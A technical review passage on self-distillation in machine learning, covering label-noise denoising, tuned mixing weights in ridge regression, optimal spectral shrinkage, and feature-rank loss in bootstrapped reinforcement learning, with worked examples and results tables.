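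The gain from self-distillation rose with the share of wrong labels in every case reported. With half the labels wrong, the best mixing weight, ξ, was above 1 in all six combinations of data and network reported in detail. On Caltech-256 with random errors, raising ξ from 1 to 1.5 increased the ResNet-34 student's gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points. With features from a VGG-16 network, the best ξ was 3.5, and the gain rose from 2.0 to 5.9 points. On Food-101 with ResNet-34, raising ξ above 1 made almost no difference.

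Das and Sanghavi used a single weight decay setting for these results and did not adjust it to the amount of noise. The students beat these teachers, but a teacher with stronger weight decay might have closed some of the gap.

### Tuning everything in a simpler model

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, avoided this problem by tuning the penalty in every round. Their inputs form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class, and each label is wrong with a fixed probability. A linear classifier learns from these labels, then retrains on its own predictions.

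They calculated the test error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random training sets. It gives an exact formula in the limit where the numbers of examples and input dimensions grow in proportion. The formula contains few enough quantities that an exhaustive search for the best settings is practical. The method is not mathematically rigorous, but its results matched simulations.

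Takanami and colleagues found that, without label noise, one round of self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noise, they compared soft targets (the teacher's probabilities) with hard ones (its predicted classes). Hard targets discard the "dark knowledge" in the probabilities, yet they gave nearly the whole gain when there were many examples and heavy noise. Soft targets had a clear advantage when data were scarce or noise was low, but the gains in those cases were small. Takanami and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from denoising. However, their study used only two classes, so soft targets could not convey which wrong classes resemble the right one, and the result is weak evidence about dark knowledge in a 100-class problem.

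In the mango example, hard targets suffice only if the teacher's prediction has the correct sign. With λ = 0.1, the teacher predicts −0.207, and rounding would restore the wrong label, −1. With λ = 0.3, it would predict about 0.18, and rounding would correct the label to +1. Soft targets can help even when the teacher is still wrong about a training example.

Self-distillation reduced error most for training sets of intermediate size. With 40% of the labels wrong and fewer than about 0.2 examples per input dimension, even ten rounds barely helped, because the teacher was too inaccurate to correct the labels. With more than about ten examples per dimension, three rounds brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on true labels, but there was less error to remove. Between these sizes, the error fell more slowly but by more in total.

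Takanami and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, again with 40% wrong labels and a trainable final layer on a frozen network. With ResNet-18 features, one round of self-distillation improved accuracy by about 5% on medium-sized training sets and hardly at all on the largest. This confirmed the predicted fall in benefit as training sets grow large, but they could not test the predicted rise because it required very small sets.

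### Retraining on predicted classes

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that retraining on a teacher's hard predictions can improve accuracy on new examples. Their model has two separable classes in D dimensions, and each label is wrong with probability p. If p is close enough to one half, retraining helps when the number of examples is between about D/(1 − 2p)² and D²/(1 − 2p)², ignoring constants, a logarithm and the separation between the classes. Below this range, the teacher's predictions may be no more accurate than the labels. The upper limit may only reflect the method of proof.

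Class separation matters because the teacher can correct wrong labels only on examples far enough from the boundary. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, 300 examples and 40% wrong labels, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were well separated. When they were closer together, accuracy was 68% both before and after retraining.

Das and colleagues also tried consensus retraining, which keeps only the examples whose predicted class matches the given label. They tested it on labels that a privacy method had randomised. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

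| Data set | Given labels correct | Test accuracy, teacher | Retrained on all predictions | Consensus retraining | Share of examples kept | Kept labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 31% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 76% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% | 11% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% | 56% | 94.8% |

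Agreement between two imperfect sources selects a smaller but much cleaner training set. The theorem does not cover this version.

Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derived the best way to combine a prediction with a given label in a similar two-class model. The student's target should be 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the true label is +1, given the prediction and the given label. If a fraction p of labels are wrong, a given label shifts the log-odds by log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 when p is 10% but only 0.2 when p is 45%. Unlike setting ξ above 1, this rule never puts negative weight on a label. A negative weight is unnecessary here because the algorithm first subtracts each example's own contribution from its prediction, leaving no influence to cancel.

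They tested a practical version on distinguishing photographs of pho from photographs of ramen, with 45% of the labels wrong. Over ten rounds, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 76.6%, compared with 64.9% for consensus retraining and 62.6% for retraining on all predictions. On chest X-rays, the advantage over consensus retraining was only 1.4 points.

### Averaging labels with many classes

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, extended the averaging argument to K classes. They approximated the function that turns class scores into probabilities by a straight line, and assumed one similarity within classes and a lower one between them. After t fits, counting the teacher's, the prediction for a training example is

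aᵗ × (its own label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × (average label in its true class) + (1 − bᵗ) × (equal probabilities).

Here a is the fraction of the individual differences that remains after one fit, and b is the same fraction for the class averages, with a < b. Over repeated rounds, the example's own label fades before the class average does, but too many rounds do harm because the class average fades too.

The model corrects every wrong label if, in each class, the share of right labels exceeds the share of any particular wrong label by more than 1/((b/a)ᵗ − 1). The right label therefore has to be the most common one in its class, but it need not be in the majority. Suppose b/a = 2, there are ten classes and half the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine. The right label has a share of 50% and each wrong one 5.6%, a lead of 44 points. The teacher would need a lead of over 100 points, which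 is impossible, but the first student needs only 33. With 70% wrong labels, the lead falls to 22 points, which is too small for the first student but enough for the second, which needs 14.

Jeong and Chung also proposed a shortcut, in which the student's target gives a probability of one half to each of the teacher's two most likely classes. In their model, one such round corrects every label whenever the right label is the most common, even by a tiny margin. They tested the shortcut on CIFAR-100 by training a final layer on a frozen ResNet-34. With 85% random label errors, the teacher reached 35.3% accuracy, three ordinary rounds reached 38.4% and the shortcut reached 42.2%. With 70% errors, the shortcut reached 52.0%, slightly below the 52.9% from one ordinary round.

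### When averaging does not help

Averaging removes errors only if similar examples do not share them. If the shopper had wrongly labelled eight of the ten mangoes, the average would be −0.6, and self-distillation would push the predictions for the two correctly labelled mangoes towards the wrong answer. This can happen when the noise depends on the input, for example if annotators consistently mistake one breed of dog for another. Self-distillation still helped in Das and Sanghavi's experiments with errors between similar classes, but with 50% wrong labels spread over four or five classes, the right label was still by far the most common. Das and colleagues report that consensus retraining also helps with human annotation errors, although their theorem assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. When the teacher's mistakes are systematic, using outside information is safer. *Robust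 Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses a small set of clean examples to keep errors from accumulating.

A teacher that has memorised the wrong labels only passes them on to the student, and consensus retraining then keeps every example. Partial memorisation also reduces accuracy. When Das and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-34, the teacher's accuracy in one CIFAR-100 setting fell from 44.5% to 37.5%. Consensus retraining raised accuracy to 43.9%, still below the smaller teacher's.

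With clean labels, further shrinkage can only remove signal, unless the teacher overfits for some reason other than label noise. Javanmard and colleagues proved that retraining can hurt a model that is already good, even with their optimal rule. When Das and Sanghavi added no label errors, their student models lost up to 0.4 points, whereas the Born-Again DenseNets gained about one point on CIFAR-100 with its ordinary labels. Das and Sanghavi's networks had frozen features and the DenseNets did not, so this difference would be expected if gains on clean data come mainly from learning better features. But the experiments also differ in architecture and regularisation, and none of these papers compares frozen and trainable features with everything else held equal.

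## Repeated self-distillation with tuned weights, 2024–2026

Under pure self-distillation, every round shrinks the fit further, so later rounds eventually do harm. This changes if the mixing weight ξ can differ between rounds and take any value, including values below 0 or above 1. In ridge regression with a fixed λ, three rounds can reproduce any sequence of two by setting ξ = 0 in the first, so with the best weights, three rounds cannot have higher error than two. The possible improvement depends on how the extra rounds can change the shrinkage factors.

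### A polynomial in the shrinkage factor

Let k be the shrinkage factor d/(d + λ) of a single ridge fit. A student with mixing weight ξ₁ keeps a fraction f₁ = k(1 − ξ₁ + ξ₁k) of the labels' component. The target in round 2 combines the labels with this student's predictions, so the second student keeps

f₂ = k(1 − ξ₂ + ξ₂f₁) = k(1 − ξ₂ + ξ₂(1 − ξ₁)k + ξ₂ξ₁k²).

Pareek and colleagues proved that t rounds multiply the ridge fit by a polynomial of degree t in k, and that the mixing weights set its coefficients. Pure self-distillation fixes this polynomial at kᵗ. The coefficients always add up to 1, because in a direction with k = 1 the teacher returns the labels unchanged and the weights make no difference.

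The equations become linear if we replace the two mixing weights by a₁ = ξ₂(1 − ξ₁) and a₂ = ξ₂ξ₁. Then

f₂ = k(1 − a₁(1 − k) − a₂(1 − k²)).

Suppose that a direction with d = 1 contains only signal and one with d = 0.1 contains only noise, so that the ideal fractions are 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1, ridge regression keeps 0.91 and 0.50. One round with ξ = 2 removes all the noise but keeps only 0.74 of the signal. Two rounds can reach both ideal values, since there are now two equations in two unknowns:

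1 − 0.0909a₁ − 0.1736a₂ = 1.1

1 − 0.5a₁ − 0.75a₂ = 0.

The solution is a₁ ≈ 13.4 and a₂ ≈ −7.6, which corresponds to ξ₁ ≈ −1.3 and ξ₂ ≈ 5.8. The first student is worse than the original fit, since it scales the signal by 1.02 and the noise by 0.83. The second student's target is 5.8 times the first student's predictions minus 4.8 times the labels, which cancels the noise. So the two weights have to be chosen together to optimise the final student.

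The same argument works for r directions with different eigenvalues. The polynomial must equal 1 at k = 1 and take r chosen values elsewhere, and a polynomial of degree r can pass through any r + 1 such points. Pareek and colleagues proved that for at least one λ, r rounds can give every direction its best fraction. In their simulations with four directions, the error after four rounds no longer depended on λ.

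For a direction with squared signal s² and noise variance σ², the best fraction is s²/(s² + σ²), which balances lost signal against fitted noise. No method that only rescales the eigendirections can do better than this in every direction, so rounds beyond the r-th bring no further improvement.

The table uses the earlier example with a noise variance of 1, one strong direction (d = 1) with a squared signal of 20, and ten weak directions (d = 0.1) with no signal.

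| Fit | λ | Mixing weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.1 | – | 3.5 |
| Ridge, best λ | 0.26 | – | 2.3 |
| Pure self-distillation, one round | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Pure self-distillation, four rounds | 0.1 | 1 in every round | 3.3 |
| One round, best weight | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Two rounds, best weights | 0.1 | −1.2, then 5.1 | 0.95 |

The lowest error that rescaling can achieve here is 0.95. Two rounds are enough for eleven directions because the ten weak ones share an eigenvalue and all need to be scaled by the same fraction, zero. But much of the second round's advantage comes from holding λ at 0.1, since one round with λ = 0.01 and ξ = 10.8 has an error of 1.05.

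### How large the gain can be

Pareek and colleagues describe a family of problems in which r rounds reduce the excess error of ridge regression by a factor of about r. The signal must lie entirely in one of the r directions and be much stronger than the noise. The eigenvalues must all differ, and the lower bound for a single round also assumes that the largest is at most twice the smallest. In ridge regression, a large λ shrinks the signal, while a small λ keeps the noise from all r directions. With n training examples, even the best λ leaves an excess error of at least 0.98rσ²/n. In contrast, r tuned rounds can keep the signal's direction and discard the others, reducing the excess error to σ²/n.

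The paper also reports a factor-r advantage over a single round, but with a much smaller constant. Its lower bound for one round is 0.99rσ²/(512n), which exceeds σ²/n only when r is above 517, so for smaller r the theorem doesn't show that r rounds beat one.

The gain disappears in two cases. If all the eigenvalues are equal, every polynomial in k gives every direction the same fraction, and a ridge penalty can do that too. If the true coefficients all have the same squared size θ², the squared signal in a direction is dθ², and the best fraction is

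dθ²/(dθ² + σ²) = d/(d + σ²/θ²).

This is exactly the shrinkage factor of ridge regression with λ = σ²/θ², so tuned ridge is already optimal.

In the favourable case, the best weights depend on which direction contains the signal, and anyone who knew that could simply keep that direction and discard the others. The theorem therefore describes what r rounds can express, but not how well one can find the weights from data.

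For a single round, three trial values of ξ are enough to find the best weight, because the student's predictions are linear in ξ and its squared error on a validation set is therefore quadratic. If students with ξ = −1, 0 and 1 have validation errors of 1.24, 1.00 and 0.84, the error is lowest at ξ = 2.5, where it is 0.75. Two rounds require six trials, and ten rounds would require 66. Ridge regression avoids most of this training, because every student is a weighted sum of the original fit and its pure refits.

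Pareek and colleagues tried this on three public regression data sets, choosing λ and the weights on validation data. The Air Quality task is to predict hourly nitrogen dioxide levels in an Italian city from sensor readings and the weather. Its test error was 2.01 for tuned ridge, 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two. Two rounds also beat ridge on aerofoil noise measurements. Self-distillation gave no improvement on the third data set, which covers energy use by household appliances.

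The striking Air Quality result may not show the effect the theorem describes. The team scaled the labels to a variance of 1 in the training period, so an error of 2.01 is very poor. They trained on the first 30% of the record, chose the settings on the next 30% and tested on the rest. Dang and colleagues note that the data drift over time, so some of the gain from the second round may come from using the validation data to adapt the fit to later conditions. The chosen weights were −0.9 and −16.2, and the chosen λ was ten times as large as the best one for ridge.

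### Correcting a badly tuned teacher

A negative weight ξ restores some of what the teacher shrank. A ξ above 1 shrinks it further, which Das and Sanghavi had shown can help when labels are noisy. Dang and colleagues worked out when each is best for a single round of self-distillation in ridge regression.

A pure student keeps k² where its teacher keeps k, so it loses an extra k − k² = λd/(d + λ)². The teacher's own factor falls at the rate d/(d + λ)² as λ increases. The two expressions differ only by the factor λ. At any input, therefore,

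pure student's prediction = teacher's prediction + λ × (rate at which the teacher's prediction changes with λ).

A student with mixing weight ξ moves ξ times as far along the same line. To a first approximation, it predicts what the teacher would have predicted with a penalty of (1 + ξ)λ. Self-distillation can thus adjust the penalty after the teacher is trained, although for larger steps the line departs from the curve that ridge regression follows.

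Let R(λ) be the teacher's test error, R′(λ) its slope, and D(λ) the mean squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and the pure student on test data. Along the line, the test error is

R(λ) + ξλR′(λ) + ξ²D(λ).

This is smallest at

ξ* = −λR′(λ)/(2D(λ)),

where the student's error is

R(λ) − λ²R′(λ)²/(4D(λ)).

The subtracted term is positive unless R′(λ) = 0. So the best ξ strictly improves on the teacher at every λ where the test error is not stationary, provided that the teacher and the pure student make different predictions. ξ* is positive when more regularisation would have lowered the teacher's error (R′(λ) < 0) and negative when the teacher is over-regularised. The theorem needs almost no assumptions about the data, holds even if the test data come from a different distribution, and also covers kernel ridge regression.

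In the example with eleven directions, λ = 1 is nearly four times the best value, and the teacher's error is 5.3. With the best weight, −1.7, the student's error falls to 1.5. Each target is then 2.7 times the label minus 1.7 times the teacher's prediction, which counteracts the teacher's excessive shrinkage. The usual restriction to weights between 0 and 1 would have ruled out any improvement.

How much one round of self-distillation can improve on a bad teacher depends on the problem. Dang and colleagues derived formulas for inputs and signals spread evenly over all directions, as the numbers of input variables and examples grow in proportion. With five examples per input variable and a signal twice as strong as the noise, a teacher with a penalty close to zero has a total error 2.7% above that of tuned ridge, and its best student is within 0.01%. A teacher with an enormous penalty predicts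 values close to zero. Its error is about 147% above that of tuned ridge, and its best student is within 20%.

### Beating tuned ridge regression

Since the best ξ is zero at the teacher's best penalty λ*, a student can beat tuned ridge regression only if its teacher has a different penalty. Near λ*, if δ is the distance from it and R″ the curvature of the test error there, the teacher's error is higher by about R″δ²/2. The slope is about R″δ, so the best student recovers about λ*²R″²δ²/(4D). The student comes out ahead if it recovers more than the teacher lost, which happens when

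D(λ*) < λ*²R″(λ*)/2.

When this curvature test holds, a teacher tuned slightly away from λ* can produce a student that beats the best ridge fit. Even if the test fails, a teacher further from λ* may still produce one.

Dang and colleagues checked the test on four data sets. For one of them, CIFAR-10, they fitted ridge regression to the features of a pretrained ResNet-18. The test held for BlogFeedback and Air Quality, where the best student beat tuned ridge. It failed for Communities and Crime and for CIFAR-10, where the best student only matched tuned ridge. So the guaranteed gain over a mistuned teacher is sometimes no more than tuning λ would give.

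### Estimating the weight from the training data

The formula for ξ* contains the test error, which is unknown. Estimating it with a validation set would leave fewer examples for training. Dang and colleagues instead estimate the best weight from the training residuals, the differences between the labels and the predictions on the training set.

These residuals are too small because each model has already partly fitted the labels. Generalised cross-validation, an established correction, divides them by 1 − df/n, where n is the number of examples and df, the effective degrees of freedom, is the sum of the shrinkage factors. In the example with eleven directions and λ = 0.1, the teacher's df is 0.91 + 10 × 0.50 = 5.9. The pure student's factors are the squares of these, so its df is 3.3.

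Let u be the list of corrected residuals for the teacher and v the one for the pure student. A student with weight ξ then has estimated residuals (1 − ξ)u + ξv, and their mean square is smallest at

ξ = (mean of u² − mean of uv)/(mean of (u − v)²).

This method needs one pure refit for each λ, with no grid of weights and no held-out data. Dang and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the best weight as the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion. On real data, the estimated error of the best student followed its test error closely, especially for the CIFAR features, and the method correctly chose negative weights for over-regularised teachers. The proof assumes that the test data resemble the training data, so the method cannot be expected to find the right weight for a dataset that drifts over time, such as Air Quality.

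### Which labels the later rounds should use

Dang and colleagues' guarantee that the error never rises over several rounds applies to their recursive scheme, in which each student's target combines the previous round's *target* with the previous student's predictions. Setting ξ = 0 then returns the previous student, so the best weight cannot increase the error.

Earlier studies, including the one by Pareek and colleagues, combine the predictions with the original labels in every round. In this anchored scheme, ξ = 0 returns the round-0 fit, and there may be no weight that returns the previous student. Choosing the best weight for round 1 first and then the best weight for round 2 can raise the error. In the example with eleven directions and λ = 0.1, the first round lowers the error from 3.5 to 1.7 in both schemes. The second round lowers it to 1.5 in the recursive scheme but raises it to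 2.0 in the anchored one. Choosing both weights together avoids this rise and gives an error of 0.95 in either scheme.

The recursive scheme also makes the effect of each round easier to see, because each one multiplies the fraction kept in a direction by 1 − ξ(1 − k). In the two-direction example, a first round with ξ = 2 removes the noise and reduces the signal to 0.74. A second round with ξ = −3.8 multiplies the signal by 1.34, restoring it to 1, and leaves the noise at zero.

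### The best possible shrinkage

Pareek and colleagues measured error at the training inputs. The problem is harder for new inputs because the eigendirections of a finite training set differ from those of the population. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) determine the best shrinkage for new inputs in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, again letting the number of input variables grow in proportion to the number of examples.

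They compare self-distillation with the spectral shrinkage estimators, a class containing every method that finds the eigendirections of the training inputs and rescales the fit in each direction by a fixed, well-behaved function of its eigenvalue. The class includes ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and, as a limiting case, principal components regression, which fits the strongest directions fully and drops the others.

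In their main model, the inputs have equal variance in all directions except s "spikes", where it is larger by a different amount in each. If the true coefficients have a component along every spike and another outside all of them, s rounds of self-distillation with suitable penalties and weights predict as well as the best spectral shrinkage estimator, and fewer rounds do not.

Ridge regression multiplies the labels' contribution in each direction by 1/(d + λ), a constant divided by a polynomial of degree one. Each round of self-distillation with a new penalty raises the degree of both the numerator and the denominator by one. The best rule for s spikes is a polynomial of degree s divided by one of degree s + 1, so building it from ridge regression takes s rounds.

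Without spikes, tuned ridge regression is optimal in the whole class, for the same reason as in the earlier case of equal coefficients. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the size of an eigenvalue in the training data is unrelated to how much signal lies in the corresponding direction, so the best rule treats all the true coefficients as equally large.

The advantage over tuned ridge can be substantial when there are many more inputs than examples. In calculations with a single spike, the largest reduction in excess error was 45% with ten inputs per example, but only 4% with two. With two spikes, the largest reductions were 30% with seven inputs per example and 12% with 0.6. Each figure is the maximum as one spike's strength varied, and assumes that the modeller knows the best settings.

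Those settings are unusual in that each round has its own penalty, and s of the s + 1 penalties are negative. A slightly negative penalty can be harmless. In the example with two directions, a single round with λ = −0.051 and ξ = −0.95 reaches the ideal fractions of 1 and 0, which no positive λ can do in one round. But in the model with one spike, the formula for the best rule implies a negative penalty larger in magnitude than every eigenvalue of the training inputs. The training objective then has no minimum, so one can still evaluate the formula for the fit, but no training procedure would arrive at that fit.

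Lecoiu and colleagues proved that with the same penalty λ in every round, any fixed number of rounds falls short of the optimum in the spiked model. As the number of rounds grows, however, the error with the best weights approaches the lowest error that any continuous shrinkage rule can achieve, for any positive λ and a broad range of input distributions. The proof uses the fact that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval arbitrarily closely.

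### The cost of large weights

Polynomials that separate similar eigenvalues need very large coefficients. If the noisy direction in the two-direction example had d = 0.9 instead of 0.1, reaching the fractions 1 and 0 would require a₁ ≈ 2,330 and a₂ ≈ −1,221. An error of 0.1% in a₁ would change both fractions by about 0.2. In simulations by Pareek and colleagues, the best weights also grew as the singular values of the input table got closer together.

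Large weights also affect directions they were not chosen for. With a₁ ≈ 13.4 and a₂ ≈ −7.6, a third direction with d = 0.01 would keep −0.33 of its label component, compared with 0.09 under ridge regression, so the fit there would have the wrong sign. If the direction contained only noise, the two rounds would make its contribution to the error about 13 times as large as under ridge regression.

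The weights must also be chosen from a noisy estimate of the error. Lecoiu and colleagues extend generalised cross-validation to many rounds, treating the final student as a weighted sum of the original fit and its pure refits. If the absolute values of these weights add up to A, errors in the estimated quantities can grow by a factor of up to A². In the two-direction example, the weights are −4.8, 13.4 and −7.6, so A is about 26 and A² about 660. Their method therefore caps A and the number of rounds at limits that grow slowly with the number of examples. They prove that, with these limits, the selected fit asymptotically does at least as well as the best continuous shrinkage rule.

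Given these difficulties, it is unclear why anyone should use self-distillation instead of choosing the shrinkage directly. Someone who has computed the eigendirections can multiply each one by any fraction without refitting. Lecoiu and colleagues leave open whether self-distillation has a statistical or computational advantage over fitting a general shrinkage rule.

A few rounds of self-distillation have two practical advantages. They only require refitting the model, which is useful when the eigendirections take a lot of computation to find. They also leave few weights to tune, whereas tuning a separate fraction for each of a thousand directions would risk overfitting to the validation data. This second advantage shrinks with each added round, and r tuned weights for r directions are no easier to estimate than r fractions, so the case for one or two rounds is stronger than the case for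 many.

### From ridge regression to networks

There is some evidence that tuned self-distillation can help outside ridge regression. Lecoiu and colleagues simulated the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, on data with one spike. One round of self-distillation lowered the error at every teacher penalty they tried, and the teacher that produced the best student was not the lasso model with the lowest error. The comparison favours the student because it had its own penalty and a mixing weight, both chosen to minimise the error.

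There is little direct evidence for neural networks. The closest test is Dang and colleagues' ridge regression on frozen ResNet features, where training a student means refitting only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, self-distillation made up for a teacher's bad tuning but did not improve on a well-tuned teacher.

The guarantees depend on properties that networks lack. Three trials locate the best weight for a ridge student because its predictions change linearly with ξ, which a network's predictions need not do. A network retrained with ξ = 0 also differs from its teacher, so a further round can do harm even with the best ξ. Keeping the teacher when the student does worse on validation data guards against this, but that precaution works for any method. Each trial also requires a full training run, so the six trials for two rounds take a lot of compute.

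Another problem with negative weights is that the student's cross-entropy loss, unlike squared error, may have no minimum. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.1. At ξ = −0.5, the student's target for that class is −0.05, and the loss falls without limit as the student's probability for the class approaches zero. A network trained with negative weights would need squared error or a limit on how confident its predictions can become.

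The rule for the sign of ξ is easier to test on a network than the exact formulas are. The ridge theory suggests a positive ξ if stronger weight decay would lower the test error, and a negative ξ if weaker weight decay would. Nagarajan and colleagues found that self-distillation harmed the networks with the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy. If those networks were over-regularised, the rule would explain the harm and predict that a small negative ξ should help them.

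## The theory applied to reinforcement learning: loss of feature rank, 2020–2021

People rarely self-distil a classifier more than a few times, but some reinforcement-learning algorithms refit a network to its own estimates thousands of times. DQN, which learns to play Atari games from the screen, computes its targets with an older copy of the network. A typical run lasts for millions of gradient steps and updates that copy every 2,000. Mobahi and colleagues had shown that repeated refitting suppresses the weak directions of a kernel model. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) proposed that a similar process damages value networks, and that this helps explain why they often get worse with further training on the same data.

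In implicit under-parameterisation, a network has many parameters, but its learned features lose so much effective rank that it behaves like a much smaller network.

### Rewards in place of labels

Kumar and colleagues first fix the agent's behaviour and estimate only how much discounted reward it will earn. The network's input is a situation and an action, and "state" here means that pair. Let R list the reward in each state and Q_t the estimated values after t fits. The matrix P contains the probabilities of moving between states, so PQ_t lists the expected estimate for the next state. The target for the next fit is R + γPQ_t.

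In their kernel model, each fit is a ridge regression with the same penalty λ, which stands in for gradient descent that stops early. Let A be the matrix that multiplies each eigendirection by its shrinkage factor d/(d + λ). Then

Q_{t+1} = A(R + γPQ_t).

If the estimates start at zero, the first fit gives AR and the second gives A(R + γPAR). After t fits,

Q_t = A M_t R, where M_t = I + S + S² + … + S^(t−1) and S = γPA.

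The term Sʲ brings in the rewards j steps ahead. The fits shrink those rewards j + 1 times, on top of the discount. Unlike in pure self-distillation, the estimates do not decay to zero, because every round adds the rewards again.

The formula also requires every next state to be in the training data, because A describes the fit only at the training inputs.

### When every state leads to itself

The link to self-distillation is exact in the simplest case, where every state leads back to itself and P = I. Kumar and colleagues do not work out this case for the kernel model, but it follows from their recurrence. An agent that earns a reward r for ever has a true value of r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). The reward is therefore 1 − γ times the true value, and the target becomes

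(1 − γ) × true value + γ × earlier estimate.

This bootstrapped target equals the blended target of self-distillation, with mixing weight ξ = γ and the true values as labels. Repeated self-distillation with a fixed weight converges to a ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − ξ), so bootstrapping here converges to one with penalty λ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this penalty is 100 times the λ used in each fit.

The table shows the fraction of the true value that the estimates reach with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1. The last column is for fits without a penalty, where all directions behave alike.

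| Fits | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | Ratio between them | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.50% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.72% | 0.96% | 3.9 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 7.99% | 0.99% | 8.1 | 18.2% |
| Limit | 9.09% | 0.99% | 9.2 | 100% |

A single ridge fit to the true values would have kept 91% of the component in one direction and 50% in the other. Scaling down all the values equally would not change which action looks best, so the growing ratio between the fractions kept in the two directions is probably more harmful than the overall shrinkage. This ratio cannot exceed 10, the ratio of the two eigenvalues, because the limit is still an ordinary ridge fit.

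A hundredfold penalty is an extreme case, since most states lead to other states. If one step of the process multiplies a pattern of values by p on average, and the pattern is also an eigendirection of the kernel, the same algebra gives a limiting penalty of λ/(1 − γp). Berthier, Kobeissi and Bach (2022), in *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Non-parametric Temporal-Difference Learning*, use a test process that stays in the same state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise jumps to a random one. Any pattern that averages to zero has p = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the penalty grows only about ninefold, and the directions with d = 1 and d = 0.1 keep 52% and 10%. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the penalty most for patterns that persist from one step to the next.

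For more general transitions, Berthier and colleagues proved an upper bound on the squared error caused by the penalty. The bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)², and at γ = 0 it reduces to a bound for ridge regression. It assumes that each state appears in the data as often as the process visits it in the long run.

The amplification matters only if λ stays well above zero. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes that analyses of ridge regression typically let the penalty shrink as the data set grows, but that repeated fitting amplifies the bias if the penalty is fixed.

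### The rank theorem

Kumar and colleagues define the effective rank of a matrix as the smallest number of its singular values that make up at least 99% of the sum of all of them. For example, a matrix with singular values 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 has an effective rank of 2, because the first two make up 99.01% of the total.

Their theorem concerns the effective rank of M_t when S is a normal matrix, which means that its eigendirections are at right angles and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Under the theorem, for any two directions in which S has different singular values, there is an infinite sequence of rounds along which the singular value of M_t in the weaker direction keeps falling relative to the one in the stronger direction. They conclude that the effective rank of M_t never rises along this sequence. If S is also positive semi-definite, so that none of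 its eigenvalues is negative, this holds from each round to the next.

In the positive semi-definite case the proof is short. In a direction where S has eigenvalue s, M_t has the eigenvalue

1 + s + … + s^(t−1) = (1 − sᵗ)/(1 − s).

In the example where every state leads to itself, s is 0.9 for the direction with d = 1 and 0.495 for the one with d = 0.1. M starts at 1 in both directions and rises to 10 in the first and 1.98 in the second, because the series keeps growing for longer when s is larger.

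The ratio between these two values therefore levels off at about 5, whereas in pure self-distillation it would grow without limit. The theorem shows that M_t becomes more uneven, but it does not show that its rank collapses.

M_t maps rewards to values. It is also not the network's feature matrix, and in a kernel model the features never change. The value estimates can be correct even when M_t is uneven, because the map from rewards to true values, (I − γP)⁻¹, is uneven too. According to *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the singular values of this map lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) when P is symmetric, or between about 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) notes that such a map is invertible, and so never exactly low-rank, but has useful low-rank approximations under weak assumptions. If the penalty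 is zero and P is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, the theorem still applies, and the effective rank of M_t does not increase as the estimates approach the correct values.

The normality assumption is also restrictive. In many tasks the agent moves from early states to later ones and cannot go back, which generally makes S non-normal. Kumar and colleagues give a similar result for almost all matrices, using a version of effective rank based on the absolute values of the eigenvalues. They could not compute S for a real network, so they compared the two versions of effective rank on the learned features and found almost the same trends.

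Negative eigenvalues cause another difficulty, even when S is normal. Suppose two states lead to each other, so that a pattern with one high and one low value changes sign at every step. If S has an eigenvalue of −0.9 for this pattern, the series 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … adds up to only 0.53, whereas an eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 2. The stronger direction in S is therefore the weaker one in M_t, and a falling ratio between them can make M_t more even. The proof assumes that the order stays the same, so its conclusion about effective rank is secure only when S is positive semi-definite.

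### Features in a deep linear network

The second analysis lets the features change. It uses a network of at least three layers without activation functions, in which all layers but the last compute the features. As in matrix factorisation, larger singular values of the feature matrix tend to grow faster than smaller ones. Kumar and colleagues assume initial balance only for the feature layers, because balancing the output layer too would force the features to have rank one.

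To follow the features over many rounds, they replace gradient descent with a simpler problem. Each fit minimises

squared error on the targets + μ × effective rank of the features,

where μ is positive and may differ between rounds. They do not derive this regulariser. They acknowledge that the true form of the bias is unknown and choose the rank penalty to make the analysis tractable.

Suppose first that there are no rewards, there is no discounting, and every state leads to itself. The targets are then the network's own previous predictions. Copying the old weights would give zero error at the old rank, so the rank cannot rise, and the new fit can have a non-zero error only if its rank is lower. Kumar and colleagues say that the rank drops in every round, but this does not follow. Copying the weights remains the best solution if every reduction in rank would raise the error by more than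 it lowers the penalty.

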